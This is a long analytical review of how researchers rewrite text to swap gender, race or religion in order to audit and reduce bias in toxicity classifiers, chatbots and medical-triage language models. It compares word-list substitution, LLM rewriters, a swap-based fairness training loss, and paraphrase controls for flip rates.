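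Fryer and colleagues recommend accepting rewrites that score 2 when looking for unknown problems in a classifier, and setting a stricter minimum when using the rewrites to fix those problems. That seems right, as long as someone then confirms each suspected problem with a rewrite that stays closer to the original.

### Other groups, and "cisgender athletes"

The word list's advantage disappeared on other topics. Fryer and colleagues took 100 of the comments about Islam and 100 comments each about Judaism, transgender people and LGBQ+ people (their label for sexual orientations other than straight), but tested substitution on only 20 per topic. The last two columns give the average change in toxicity score for the good rewrites.

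| Topic | Good, LaMDA | Good, substitution | Toxicity change, LaMDA | Toxicity change, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBQ+ people | 48 of 99 | 10 of 20 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Transgender people | 36 of 99 | 7 of 20 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Judaism | 48 of 95 | 10 of 20 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Islam | 55 of 94 | 16 of 20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Both methods succeed 45% of the time across the first three topics. But the rate for one of them is based on only 60 substitutions, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 58%, and either method could be clearly better.

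Many words have no counterpart, which partly explains substitution's decline. Only four of the 11 words on the list for Judaism have one, and the program leaves the others, such as *Israel* and *Holocaust*, unchanged.

Replacing terms for sexuality and gender identity raises a subtler problem. People write "transgender athletes" but usually call cisgender athletes just "athletes". Someone who writes "cisgender athletes" is probably contrasting them with transgender athletes, so the new phrase still brings up the subject the rewrite was supposed to remove. Similarly, "straight marriage" suggests a debate about same-sex marriage. Replacing *Muslim* with *Christian* causes less trouble because people often call Christians Christian.

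The raters seem to have found such cases hard to judge. Fryer and colleagues report that 92.3% of the substituted LGBQ+ comments no longer referred to the group. With only 20 comments, that figure must be 12 out of 13, so the raters apparently gave no usable verdict on the other seven.

### Good candidates that the ranking missed

Many of LaMDA's failures occurred because the program that chose among its candidates did not pick a plausible one. Across the four topics, the raters rejected 200 of the 387 top-ranked rewrites. One rater then looked through the lower-ranked candidates and found a plausible rewrite in 105 of the 200 cases. Including these would raise the success rate from 48% to 75%, although one person's judgment that a rewrite is plausible is a lower standard than a majority vote on four questions.

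The ranking formula probably caused much of this. It favours candidates that resemble the original, and leaving some references in increases the resemblance. For the comment "The imam told Muslims to vote", a candidate that changes only *Muslims* to *people* has a higher BLEU than one that also changes *imam* to *mayor*, but only the second removes Islam completely. The attribute classifier should reject the first candidate, but it missed many such cases. It would make more sense to rank the candidates that pass the similarity filters by the classifier's confidence that the reference is gone.

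### Do varied rewrites find more bias?

Fryer and colleagues gave the good rewrites to Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that scores comments from 0 to 1. In the main test on Islam, the average score fell by 0.08 after substitution, 0.15 after LaMDA's rewrites and 0.17 after deletion. The originals were harmless too, so these drops suggest that references to Islam were raising the toxicity scores.

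One suggested reason substitution finds less bias is that it stays within the same topic. If a classifier is more likely to flag text that mentions any religion, replacing Islam with Christianity won't reveal the problem. On this view, more varied rewrites would reveal more.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because deletion is the least varied method and produced the largest fall. Both deletion and LaMDA's rewrites can remove religion altogether. For LGBQ+ and transgender people, substitution produced larger falls than LaMDA, though these averages cover only ten and seven comments. The averages also cover different comments for each method, since each had its own set of good rewrites. Some of LaMDA's good rewrites include unrelated edits that could have lowered the score. A comparison on comments that every method rewrote well would have been more convincing.

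Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API, the classifier used in the test, after 31 December 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), so researchers will no longer be able to repeat the test on it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call the API the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research (*Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026).

### What newer models have changed

There seems to be no published rerun of the Islam test with a current model, so the evidence for progress is indirect.

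Prompting has largely replaced specialised models like Polyjuice. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to make film reviews harder to classify while changing them as little as possible. The model's edits were nearly as small as those of human experts (average edit distance 0.162 versus 0.136). *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that prompted models sometimes beat Polyjuice at both achieving the intended effect and changing few words.

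Newer models can also write implicit references when prompted. *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to replace explicit labels with cues, so that "a gay man" became "Paul, who attended with his husband". Two people checked 40% of the rewrites. This reverses LaMDA's task but requires the same knowledge of which cues imply an attribute.

Models can now also do some of the checking. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman and colleagues (2024) used one model to rewrite texts for other identities and another, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to correct errors and flag rewrites that no longer made sense in context. In one flagged rewrite, a request for an LGBTQ+ bar had become a request for "a cool straight bar", which could sound exclusionary. After reviewing the flagged cases by hand, they removed 43 of about 16,000 examples.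 They don't report how many bad rewrites Gemini missed, so this figure isn't an error rate.

Prompting a language model still involves a choice between close and varied rewrites. Bauer, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, had a language model replace the social groups in Dutch comments, once with a fixed list of 85 terms and once without. With the list, the model turned an idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into a meaningless phrase about making someone white. Without the list, its replacements were more plausible but sometimes strayed too far, for example when it replaced a football club's colours with terms for education. A hate speech detector trained on the freer rewrites was 79% accurate, the same as one trained on plain word substitution.

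## Word lists combined with language models, and a training method that keeps to word rules

A fixed word list restricts a rewriter to changing the listed words, while a language model can check whether a change makes sense in context. Recent systems combine the two but differ in how much of the text the model may change.

### Choosing one word from a list

The pipeline in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* gives the language model very little freedom. It tries to balance how often a training corpus mentions each gender, three age groups and five religions. GPT-4.1 suggested the words for each group, and a person removed unsuitable ones. The researchers ran the pipeline on 50 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia. After deleting strongly stereotyped sentences, it handles each remaining sentence that contains a listed word as follows:

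1. Skip the sentence if it contains a year from 1000 to 2029 or a keyword such as *president*, *vote*, *war* or *died*, because a rewrite could falsify history or politics.
2. Check whether the corpus still needs swaps. They go only from the most common group to a less common one.
3. Choose a replacement from the target group's list. A language model picks the word in 80% of cases, and the program draws one at random in the other 20%, for variety.
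4. Ask a language model whether the new sentence is valid.

The prompt for step 3 contains the sentence, the word to replace, the candidates, the selection criteria and an instruction to answer with one word. The model therefore can't change the rest of the sentence, even to repair it, and can't reject all the candidates. One worked example in the prompt uses the sentence "The Christians gathered for worship", with candidates that include *Buddhist* but not *Buddhists*. The example gives *Buddhist* as the best choice, on the grounds that "Buddhist gathered for worship" flows well.

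In step 4, the model receives a prompt containing both versions and must answer with one word, VALID or INVALID. To be valid, the new version must be grammatical and factually correct. The prompt gives "The man is pregnant" as an example of an invalid rewrite, whereas PANDA kept such cases to include transgender people.

The model sees only one sentence, so it often can't tell whether a statement is true. In one original sentence, a billionaire tech investor says he has enough backing for a plan to split California into six states. The pipeline changed *he* to *she*, although the investor was presumably a real man. The keyword filter missed this sentence because it mentions a ballot but contains none of the keywords. The filter would also needlessly skip "He ran 1500 metres", because 1500 looks like a year.

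### What one validator found in 100 sentences

One person compared the pipeline with plain swapping on samples of 100 sentences. In the table, "imbalance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of mentions and an equal share. For gender, men had 71.6% of the mentions, so the imbalance was 0.216.

| Axis | Method | Sentences changed | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Correct decisions |
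|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain swapping | 190,000 (38%) | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Pipeline | 80,000 (16%) | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Plain swapping | 18,000 (34%) | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Pipeline | 1,300 (2%) | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Plain swapping | 6,100 (30%) | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Pipeline | 1,200 (6%) | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

The researchers' summary is that the pipeline is over 70% correct and plain swapping is under 50% correct. The pipeline's figure holds for gender and age but not for religion.

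Leaving a sentence alone can also count as a "correct decision". The pipeline changed only 2% of the sentences with an age word, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two rewrites. The 78% would then mostly measure how often the pipeline was right to do nothing. Even for gender, only about 16 of the 100 sentences would be rewrites. The researchers also judged these refusals by the pipeline's own checks, so skipping a harmless sentence because it contained *died* may have counted as correct. Only one person validated the decisions, so we can't know whether someone else would have agreed.

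Plain swapping also looks far worse here than in the count by Gupta and colleagues, who found errors in 4.4% of their gender-swapped sentences. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as an error. In this check, a grammatical swap is wrong if the sentence shouldn't have changed, as when it is about a real person, and news and Wikipedia contain many such sentences. The samples here also seem to come only from sentences with a listed word, while many of the sentences Gupta and colleagues checked may have had nothing to swap.

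For age and religion, the baseline is also a poor version of word-list substitution, because it replaces a word with a random one from the target group's list rather than a fixed counterpart. It changed "spoiling our children" to "spoiling our midlevels" and a Catholic school to a "muni school" (a *muni* is a Hindu sage), while the pipeline produced "millennials" and "Hindu school". A list that paired *Catholic* with *Hindu* would have avoided the second error without a language model.

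### Correct rewrites or many rewrites

For gender, the pipeline achieved a better balance than plain swapping with fewer than half as many changes, probably because plain swapping overcorrected. The corpus had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, so changing at least one male word in each of 190,000 sentences would put women slightly in the majority. Plain swapping's imbalance of 0.121 therefore probably means that women ended up with about 62% of the mentions. The pipeline avoids this by counting how many swaps it needs, which plain swapping could also do.

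The pipeline barely changed the balance for age and religion. The researchers explain that people often mention gender in passing, through pronouns, but usually mention age or religion only when it matters to the sentence. Few such sentences still make sense after a swap.

Plain swapping may still produce more good rewrites in total. If 23% of its 18,000 age rewrites are right, it produces about 4,000 good ones and 14,000 bad ones, while the pipeline produces at most 1,300 good ones. The pipeline's smaller set is clearly better for a fairness test, because each bad rewrite can create a false finding. It's less clearly better for training data, because it barely reduces the imbalance. The researchers suggest letting users adjust how strict the filter is.

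### Letting the model rephrase the sentence

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap the gendered words and then have Llama-3-8B rephrase the result with more context (*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*). They argue that plain swaps are too simple and unlike natural text, so training on them damages a model's language ability.

Their filter removes the 30% of rewrites that most confuse the smaller model they want to train. The program samples several rephrasings of each rewrite and groups those that mean the same thing, which it takes to be true if each implies the other. It then adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the *semantic entropy*:

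$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_j \mid x)$$

Here x is the rewrite and the C_j are the groups of rephrasings. If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, there is one group with probability 1 and the entropy is 0. If they have four equally likely meanings, the entropy is about 1.39.

This filter can remove confusing sentences, but it doesn't check whether the gender is right or whether the rewrite still matches the original. Adding context usually adds facts. If "She was late for the meeting" became "She was late for the meeting because her son was ill", the rewrite would be clear enough to pass easily, but it would add a child who isn't in the original and perhaps reinforce a stereotype. Parihar and colleagues report no human check of the rewrites.

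Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, give the original sentence directly to GPT-4. They instruct it to change only names, pronouns and similar markers, to keep the label, and to add no facts or stereotypes. GPT-4 writes two versions of each sentence. Programs then discard any version that is malformed, toxic, stereotyped or a near-duplicate, and check that each version has the target attribute and the original label, either by looking for particular words or by requiring a classifier to be at least 75% confident.

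The method includes a human check of about 5% of the accepted rewrites, but Karri and Mallireddy report no error rate from it. Their three published examples aren't reassuring:

| Original | Rewrite by GPT-4 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "He mans the grill" | "She tends the grill" | *Mans* didn't need to change |
| An obstetrician tells "her patient that she should avoid heavy lifting" | The obstetrician advises "the pregnant patient" about "her third trimester" | The patient is still a woman, and the obstetrician no longer has a gender |
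| Bridesmaids help a woman "zip up her wedding dress" | Groomsmen help a man "fasten his tie" | The dress has become a tie |

Karri and Mallireddy present these as improvements on plain swapping. The wedding rewrite sounds more natural than one that puts a man in a wedding dress, but it breaks the instruction to add no facts. It also preserves the association between women and dresses.

### Better rewrites or only more varied text?

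Both papers evaluate their rewrites mainly by testing the models trained on them. Parihar and colleagues use StereoSet, a benchmark with two scores. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a stereotyped sentence above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of cases in which it ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one. A combined score multiplies the language score by min(s, 100 − s)/50, where s is the stereotype score.

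| Model | Extra training | Stereotype score | Language score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 |
| BERT | Swapped text | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 |
| BERT | Swapped and rephrased text | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 |
| GPT-2 | Swapped text | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 |
| GPT-2 | Swapped and rephrased text | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 |

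For BERT, rephrasing raised the combined score by 9.8 points. If the stereotype score had stayed at 58.55, the combined score would still have risen by 8.5 points, so nearly all of the gain comes from better language modelling. That improvement could come from training on fluent text written by a larger model. To test this, Parihar and colleagues would have had to also train a model on the original sentences, rephrased without swapping anyone's gender.

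Karri and Mallireddy's test has a similar problem and is much easier. Their classifier only has to detect whether a sentence mentions cash, which a search for the word "cash" would do perfectly. The gap in accuracy between sentences about men and women was 7.2 percentage points with the original data, 0.7 with plain swaps and 1.9 with GPT-4's rewrites. However, overall accuracy was higher with GPT-4's rewrites (99.1%) than with plain swaps (95.6%), perhaps because the classifier saw more varied sentences. The test may also have been easier, since the paper seems to describe splitting each dataset into training and test sets after augmentation, which could put one version of a sentence in the training set and another in the test set.

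*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* includes a model trained on unchanged text as a control, which many such experiments lack. The table shows the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B. BBQ measures stereotyped answers to questions that the given text doesn't answer, and a score of 0 is ideal. The last two columns use the same imbalance measure as before to show how unevenly the model mentions men and women when it completes sentences like "The engineer is a" or "The nurse is a".

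| Extra training | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | BBQ | Stereotypically male jobs | Stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 0.112 | 0.29, more men | 0.21, more women |
| Unchanged text | 60.3 | 0.016 | 0.30, more men | 0.10, more women |
| Plain swaps | 63.1 | 0.056 | 0.14, more women | 0.35, more women |
| Pipeline | 62.5 | 0.077 | 0.03, more men | 0.24, more women |

Both kinds of swapping reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, but training on unchanged text (the second row) reduced it more, so the benefit may come from the extra training itself. Swapping did affect the sentence completions. The model mentioned women more often for both kinds of job, which reduced bias for engineers but increased it for nurses. Plain swapping increased mentions of women the most, as one would expect if women had become the majority in its data.

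These results are weak evidence of the quality of individual rewrites. Lu and colleagues' crude swap likewise removed more bias than their grammatical one. A fairer model is evidence that the training data had a useful mixture of groups and contexts, but someone still has to read the rewrites to know whether they are faithful.

### Swapping words inside a training loop

Demir and colleagues rewrite prompts without a language model. They use the rewrites to train a chatbot to give equally good answers to different people. The chatbot gets two prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, and writes 16 answers to each. A reward model grades the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely.

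The usual training method, GRPO, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it can't detect that the chatbot treats the two people differently, and it can even encourage this. Demir and colleagues found that the reward model scores an answer slightly higher when it is paired with the prompt that produced it, which rewards tailoring answers to gender or race.

Comparing the average grades for the two prompts wouldn't be reliable, because the reward model favours prompts about men and white people. Demir and colleagues instead take the answers written for the man, rewrite them to refer to a woman, and grade them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. They then do the reverse. The training penalty is

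$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[r(x,y)] - E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[r(x',y')] - E[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

where x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are answers to them, r is the grade, E is the average and τ is the word swap. Suppose the woman's own answers average 12 and the rewritten answers average 10. The gap is 2. If the reward model adds 3 points to everything under her prompt, the averages become 15 and 13, and the gap is still 2.

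### Protected phrases and pronoun rules

The swap uses a fixed list of gendered nouns, pronouns and the titles *Mr.* and *Ms.* For race, it exchanges only *black* and *white*. It makes all the replacements at once, so "men and women" becomes "women and men". If it first changed every *men* to *women* and then every *women* to *men*, the result would be "men and men".

The program does not change quotations, computer code, web and email addresses, or fixed phrases such as *Black Friday*, *White House* and *white wine*. It can therefore change "a Black entrepreneur" to "a White entrepreneur" and keep *Black Friday* in the same sentence. This is a practical way to handle words with several senses, but somebody has to think of each phrase. Protecting quotations can also make pronouns unclear. "Her manager said, 'She is ready'" would become "His manager said, 'She is ready'", in which the two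 pronouns no longer clearly refer to the same person.

The program uses the neighbouring words to choose a pronoun. *Her* becomes *him* after verbs such as *gave* or before words such as *tomorrow*, and *his* otherwise. This rule correctly turns "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" into "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it", but taken literally, it would also turn "I gave her book back" into "I gave him book back". Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can fail on rare constructions.

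### Two swaps restore the text

Applying the swap twice returns the original text, that is, τ(τ(y)) = y. This is possible because the pronoun rules depend only on neighbouring words, so the program uses the same rule in both directions.

The training method requires that swapping a text twice restores the original. Suppose the chatbot treats both people alike, so the man's answers are swapped versions of the woman's. The second gap in the formula is then zero. The first gap compares the woman's answers with swapped versions of the man's, which are now her own answers swapped twice. If two swaps didn't restore the text, the formula could penalise a fair chatbot.

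For swaps to be reversible, each word in the list must also have exactly one partner in each context. The list in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* pairs *uncle* with *aunt*, *auntie* and *aunty*, so a program using it could turn *auntie* into *uncle* and then *uncle* into *aunt*.

Swapping twice is an easy way to test other rewriters too, because it needs no reference rewrite. A second swap would probably turn GPT-4's "She tends the grill" into "He tends the grill", which would show that GPT-4 had needlessly replaced *mans*.

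But a rewrite can pass the test and still be wrong. A list that always exchanges *her* and *his* turns "next to her" into "next to his" and back again, so it passes despite the error. A program that changes nothing also passes, as does a swap that turns a man's son into a daughter. The test can also fail a good rewrite, such as one that changes *fireman* to *firefighter*, because the new word doesn't show which gender to restore. A useful check would therefore combine reversibility with separate tests of whether the grammar is correct and whether the attribute changed.

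### Why they didn't use a language model

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could handle names, coreference and more complex rewrites. Their first reason for not using one is the amount of computation it would need. The pipeline for training data edits each sentence at most once, but the chatbot writes new answers throughout training. With 32 answers for each pair of prompts, even one pair per step would require 32,000 rewrites over 1,000 steps.

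Their other reason is that a language model could introduce demographic changes of its own. If it added reassurance whenever it rewrote an answer for a woman, the reward model's score would reflect the rewriter's bias as well as the chatbot's. A word rule makes cruder mistakes, but it can't change the tone or the advice in this way.

They did use language models to prepare the prompts. Kimi K2.5 wrote the pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them. This was a much smaller job that they only had to do once.

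The word rules leave names and indirect cues unchanged, and Demir and colleagues don't report how often the swap makes a mistake. If the swap turned "Maria said she was ready" into "Maria said he was ready", the reward model might give the swapped version a lower grade, and training would count the difference as unequal treatment. The chatbot could reduce such penalties by mentioning gender less, since the swap doesn't change answers that contain no listed words.

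### Results of the training

Ordinary training made the chatbot more helpful but made its answers differ more between groups. In one example, a user asks how to help "black grandma" find a Medicare plan. The chatbot with ordinary training replies that this requires "culturally competent" support, but doesn't say so about "white grandma". The chatbot trained with the new method gives general advice in both cases.

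Three language models graded the answers for consistent advice, assumed ability, tone and unnecessary comments about the person's gender or race. The new method scored highest overall, and ordinary training scored lowest on all four criteria. Helpfulness on other prompts was about the same.

The swap alone doesn't explain this success. Another version also used it, but averaged each answer's grades under the two prompts, so an answer with unequal grades of 10 and 2 would beat one with two grades of 5. That version told a woman asking about mortgages that women often prefer fixed rates, but didn't mention this to a man. A version that compared average grades without swapping also scored lower than the full method, which suggests that grading both sets of answers under the same prompt helps.

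All the methods slowed the growth of bias, but the gap between groups still grew on DiscrimEval, which tests yes-or-no decisions about people. When Demir and colleagues added prompts for which the answer should depend on gender or race, the gap was as large as with ordinary training. The chatbot also did worse than the ordinary one on multiple-choice questions where different treatment was correct.

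## Patient descriptions: separating the effect of gender or race from the effect of rewording

Suppose a language model recommends a scan for a man with headaches, but not after a tester changes the patient to a woman. The patient's gender may be the cause, but so may the rewording, since models often change their answers after harmless edits. To tell the two apart, the tester needs to know how often rewording alone changes the answer. The fairscore doesn't include this comparison, and neither do most medical audits.

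### Paraphrases as a control

Yang and colleagues began with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender matters to the answer. They made two edited versions of each question, one with the patient's gender swapped and one paraphrased with the gender unchanged.

The swap replaced every gendered term. For the paraphrase, GPT-5.2 reworded one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap did. In another dataset, the only sign of one patient's gender is "28F", so the swap changes one of 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase also changes one, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

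Paraphrases that change more of the text also change more answers. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, one model gave a different answer to 6% of questions about whether a patient could manage at home. When they changed 60% of the tokens, it gave a different answer to 14%.

The table shows the *flip rate*, the share of answers that changed, for two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the exam questions.

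| Model | Gender swap | Paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

For the smaller model, the difference is about seven questions out of 919, which could easily be chance. For the larger model, it is about 13 questions, which is less likely to be chance. Gender seems to affect the larger model a little, but most of the 7.4% could be due to rewording.

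The p-values come from a bootstrap test with 10,000 samples. Each sample contains 919 questions drawn at random from the original 919, with repeats allowed, and keeps each question's swap and paraphrase together. The test recalculates the difference between the two flip rates for each sample. The p-value is the share of samples in which the swap changed no more answers than the paraphrase did.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

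Like the fairscore, a flip rate counts only changes in the final answer. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the model's probabilities. For each text i, they calculate

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

Here pᵢ is the original text, pᵢ′ is the gender swap and pᵢ″ is the paraphrase. The function d measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ between two texts. For example, d can be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A t-test then checks whether the average Δ is above zero.

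Suppose the model gives "yes, order a scan" a probability of 0.70 for the original, 0.60 after the swap and 0.68 after the paraphrase. The divergences are about 0.0079 and 0.0003, so Δ is 0.0076. The answer is "yes" in all three cases, so neither change would count towards the flip rate. One text proves little, but a positive average over hundreds of texts would show that the swap affects the model more than rewording does. The method only works if the tester can see the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

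Yang and colleagues applied this approach to the MedPerturb dataset, whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models' medical decisions. Using 100 patient descriptions, they ran 120 tests, one for each combination of two Llama models, three yes-or-no questions, four kinds of edit and five measures. The edit had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase in only five tests. All five involved rewrites that added expressive language, such as "really" and exclamation marks, and none involved gender.

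A sample of 100 is small, so a weak gender effect could have gone unnoticed, but the method does find strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the swap changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

A simpler control is to run the same prompt several times and see how often the answer changes. This doesn't seem to be enough. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 it had no significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. (The two comparisons use different statistics, which may account for some of the gap.)

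### Race and pain treatment

Q-Pain is a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, with blanks for the patient's race, gender and name. Its creators found in 2021 that the language model GPT-2 Large refused pain treatment to some groups more often than others, particularly Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight groups and, after correcting for the number of tests, found a significant difference in five of the 28 pairs of groups. In four of those five pairs, a paraphrase of the same size also significantly changed the probability of refusal.

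This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because paraphrases had a significant effect in 18 of the 28 comparisons overall. About three matches in five would therefore be expected even if the two kinds of effect were unrelated. A significant paraphrase effect also shows only that rewording can change the model's refusals, not that it caused the gap between two particular groups.

A second analysis tested the direction of the effect by checking whether GPT-2 Large and two newer Qwen models were less likely to recommend treatment for Black or Asian men than for white men. None of the six comparisons with paraphrases was significant.

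Young and Matthews, who also wrote *EQUITRIAGE*, later tested 17 more recent models in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), using the Q-Pain cases and six of their own. They either stated the patient's race and sex or indicated them with a name, and used several names for each group so that one unusual name couldn't distort the result. None of their 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The differences in pain ratings were all smaller than one point on a ten-point scale, but the opioid results were less precise and don't rule out real differences.

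### The same flip rate can hide a bias

A swap that flips no more answers than a control does can still disadvantage one group. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why. They reran identical prompts and found that six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions with no edit at all. They call this rate the *instability floor*. If a model admits a patient with probability p when he is a man and q when she is a woman, the expected flip rate is

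$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The term in square brackets is the sum of the two floors, so the flip rate is their average plus the *square* of the bias. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the average floor is 49% and the flip rate is 50%, only one percentage point higher, even though the model would admit about 100 fewer women than men across 1,000 such patients.

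A tester should therefore also check which way the answers change. Yang and colleagues did this with biographies of professors and nurses. In one Qwen model, swapping gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. That would lower a 50% chance to 38%, though the model was usually so confident that its answer stayed the same.

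### When the right answer depends on the patient's sex

None of these calculations can determine whether a model *should* respond to gender. In medicine it sometimes should, and swapping the gender can then make the original answer wrong, as changing an aunt to an uncle did in the entailment example.

*EQUITRIAGE* leaves out cases tied to the patient's sex. Its 9,368 patient descriptions come from the records of a Boston emergency department, with obstetric cases removed. Another 22 cases, which are among the 9,368, involve sex-linked complaints. These have no swapped version, so they don't count towards the flip rate.

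This rule covers conditions that only one sex can have, but not those that are more common in one sex, so chest pain stayed in. It produced the most lopsided result: DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. *EQUITRIAGE* interprets this as bias, which fits evidence that hospitals underestimate heart attacks in women. Heart disease is more common in men at many ages, so some difference might be justified. A ratio of nine to one seems hard to defend that way, but a clinician would have to judge how large a difference, if any, is right.

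Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest deciding before the test which differences would be clinically defensible. They list the attribute and task for each such difference, along with its direction, and exclude these combinations from claims about bias. This prevents researchers from explaining away an unwelcome result afterwards.

The same problem arises with other attributes. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one line about race, insurance, housing or similar matters to otherwise unchanged medical descriptions of children. They told the models to ignore this information unless it directly changed the clinical urgency. But one of the lines reports a hospital stay for a related complaint within the past 30 days, which a nurse might reasonably take into account. A model that changes its rating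 after reading that line may be disobeying the instruction without making a medical mistake.

### Changing the gender word, the name or both

The Boston records contain no names, so *EQUITRIAGE* adds a first name that fits the patient's gender and race. Its main swap changes both the gender word and the name but keeps the race, so a Black woman called Keisha becomes a Black man called DeShawn. Two other versions change only the gender word or only the name.

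The table shows the results for two models that rated urgency from 1 to 5. The "ratio" is the number of flips that gave the woman the less urgent rating, divided by the number that gave it to the man. A ratio of 1 means flips were equally common in both directions.

| Change to "Keisha, 59-year-old female" | Gemini-3-Flash flips | Gemini-3-Flash ratio | DeepSeek-V3.1 flips | DeepSeek-V3.1 ratio |
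|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender word: "Keisha, 59-year-old male" | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name: "Aaliyah, 59-year-old female" | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |

The first version measures the effect of a consistent change of identity. The second isolates the effect of the explicit gender word, but the patient's name then doesn't match that word. The third replaces one Black woman's name with another, so it measures how a change of name affects the model when gender and race stay the same. It works much like a paraphrase baseline, although *EQUITRIAGE* doesn't use it as one. It doesn't show the effect of a man's name on its own, and its ratio doesn't measure gender bias because both patients are women.

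For DeepSeek, replacing one woman's name with another (or one man's with another) changed nearly as many ratings as the full swap did. The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence of bias than their number. A ratio of 2.15 implies that DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 770 of the cases where the rating changed, and the man less urgent in about 360. Random changes would have split roughly evenly.

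*EQUITRIAGE* also concludes from the flip rates alone that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each rate exceeds 5%, the limit it had set in advance for random variation. It tested that limit on only one model, Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 ratings when given the same text twice.

Another of its experiments suggests that the limit was too low for some of the other models. In the "blind" version, a program removes the name, age and gender and makes the pronouns neutral, so the two descriptions in each pair should be identical. DeepSeek still gave them different ratings in 11.9% of pairs, and Nemotron-3-Super in 63.5%. The most likely explanation is that these models often change their ratings at random. If so, DeepSeek's 12.0% flip rate is not evidence of bias. But its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 when the descriptions were blind, as one would expect if the original imbalance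 was real.

The Gemini results are harder to interpret because the tests used two online services. *EQUITRIAGE* suggests that Gemini's bias appears only when the name and gender word change together. But it ran the full swap on one service and the separate changes on another, and it seems to have compared the separate changes with original ratings from the first service. A further version on the second service, which removed the name and gender but kept the age, also had a flip rate of 18.0%. The change of service may have caused many of these flips.

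### Choosing a rewriter

The safest option is to use patient descriptions that don't need a rewriter. Q-Pain has blanks to fill in, and the *EQUITRIAGE* descriptions state name, age and gender in a single line, so a program can change these details without altering the rest of the text. Ordinary medical notes need either a word swap or a model trained to rewrite them.

A word swap makes small edits, which are easy to match with paraphrases. In the MedPerturb tests, when an edit changed at most 5% of the tokens, GPT-5.2 produced a paraphrase that changed nearly the same amount of text in 153 of 157 cases. When the edit changed more than 20%, GPT-5.2 did so in only 43 of 196.

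Yang and colleagues found that larger paraphrases flip more answers and that very large edits are hard to match. This suggests that a learned rewriter that rephrases freely would be harder to use in a fairness test, but none of these studies compared one with a word swap on the same patients.

It would also make sense to use the same rewriter for the gender swaps and the paraphrases. In MedPerturb, a Llama model swapped the gender and GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, so the two edits could differ in style even when they were the same size. A tester could instead have the rewriter change the woman to a man and back. The result would keep the original gender but include any incidental changes the rewriter made, though this too is untested.

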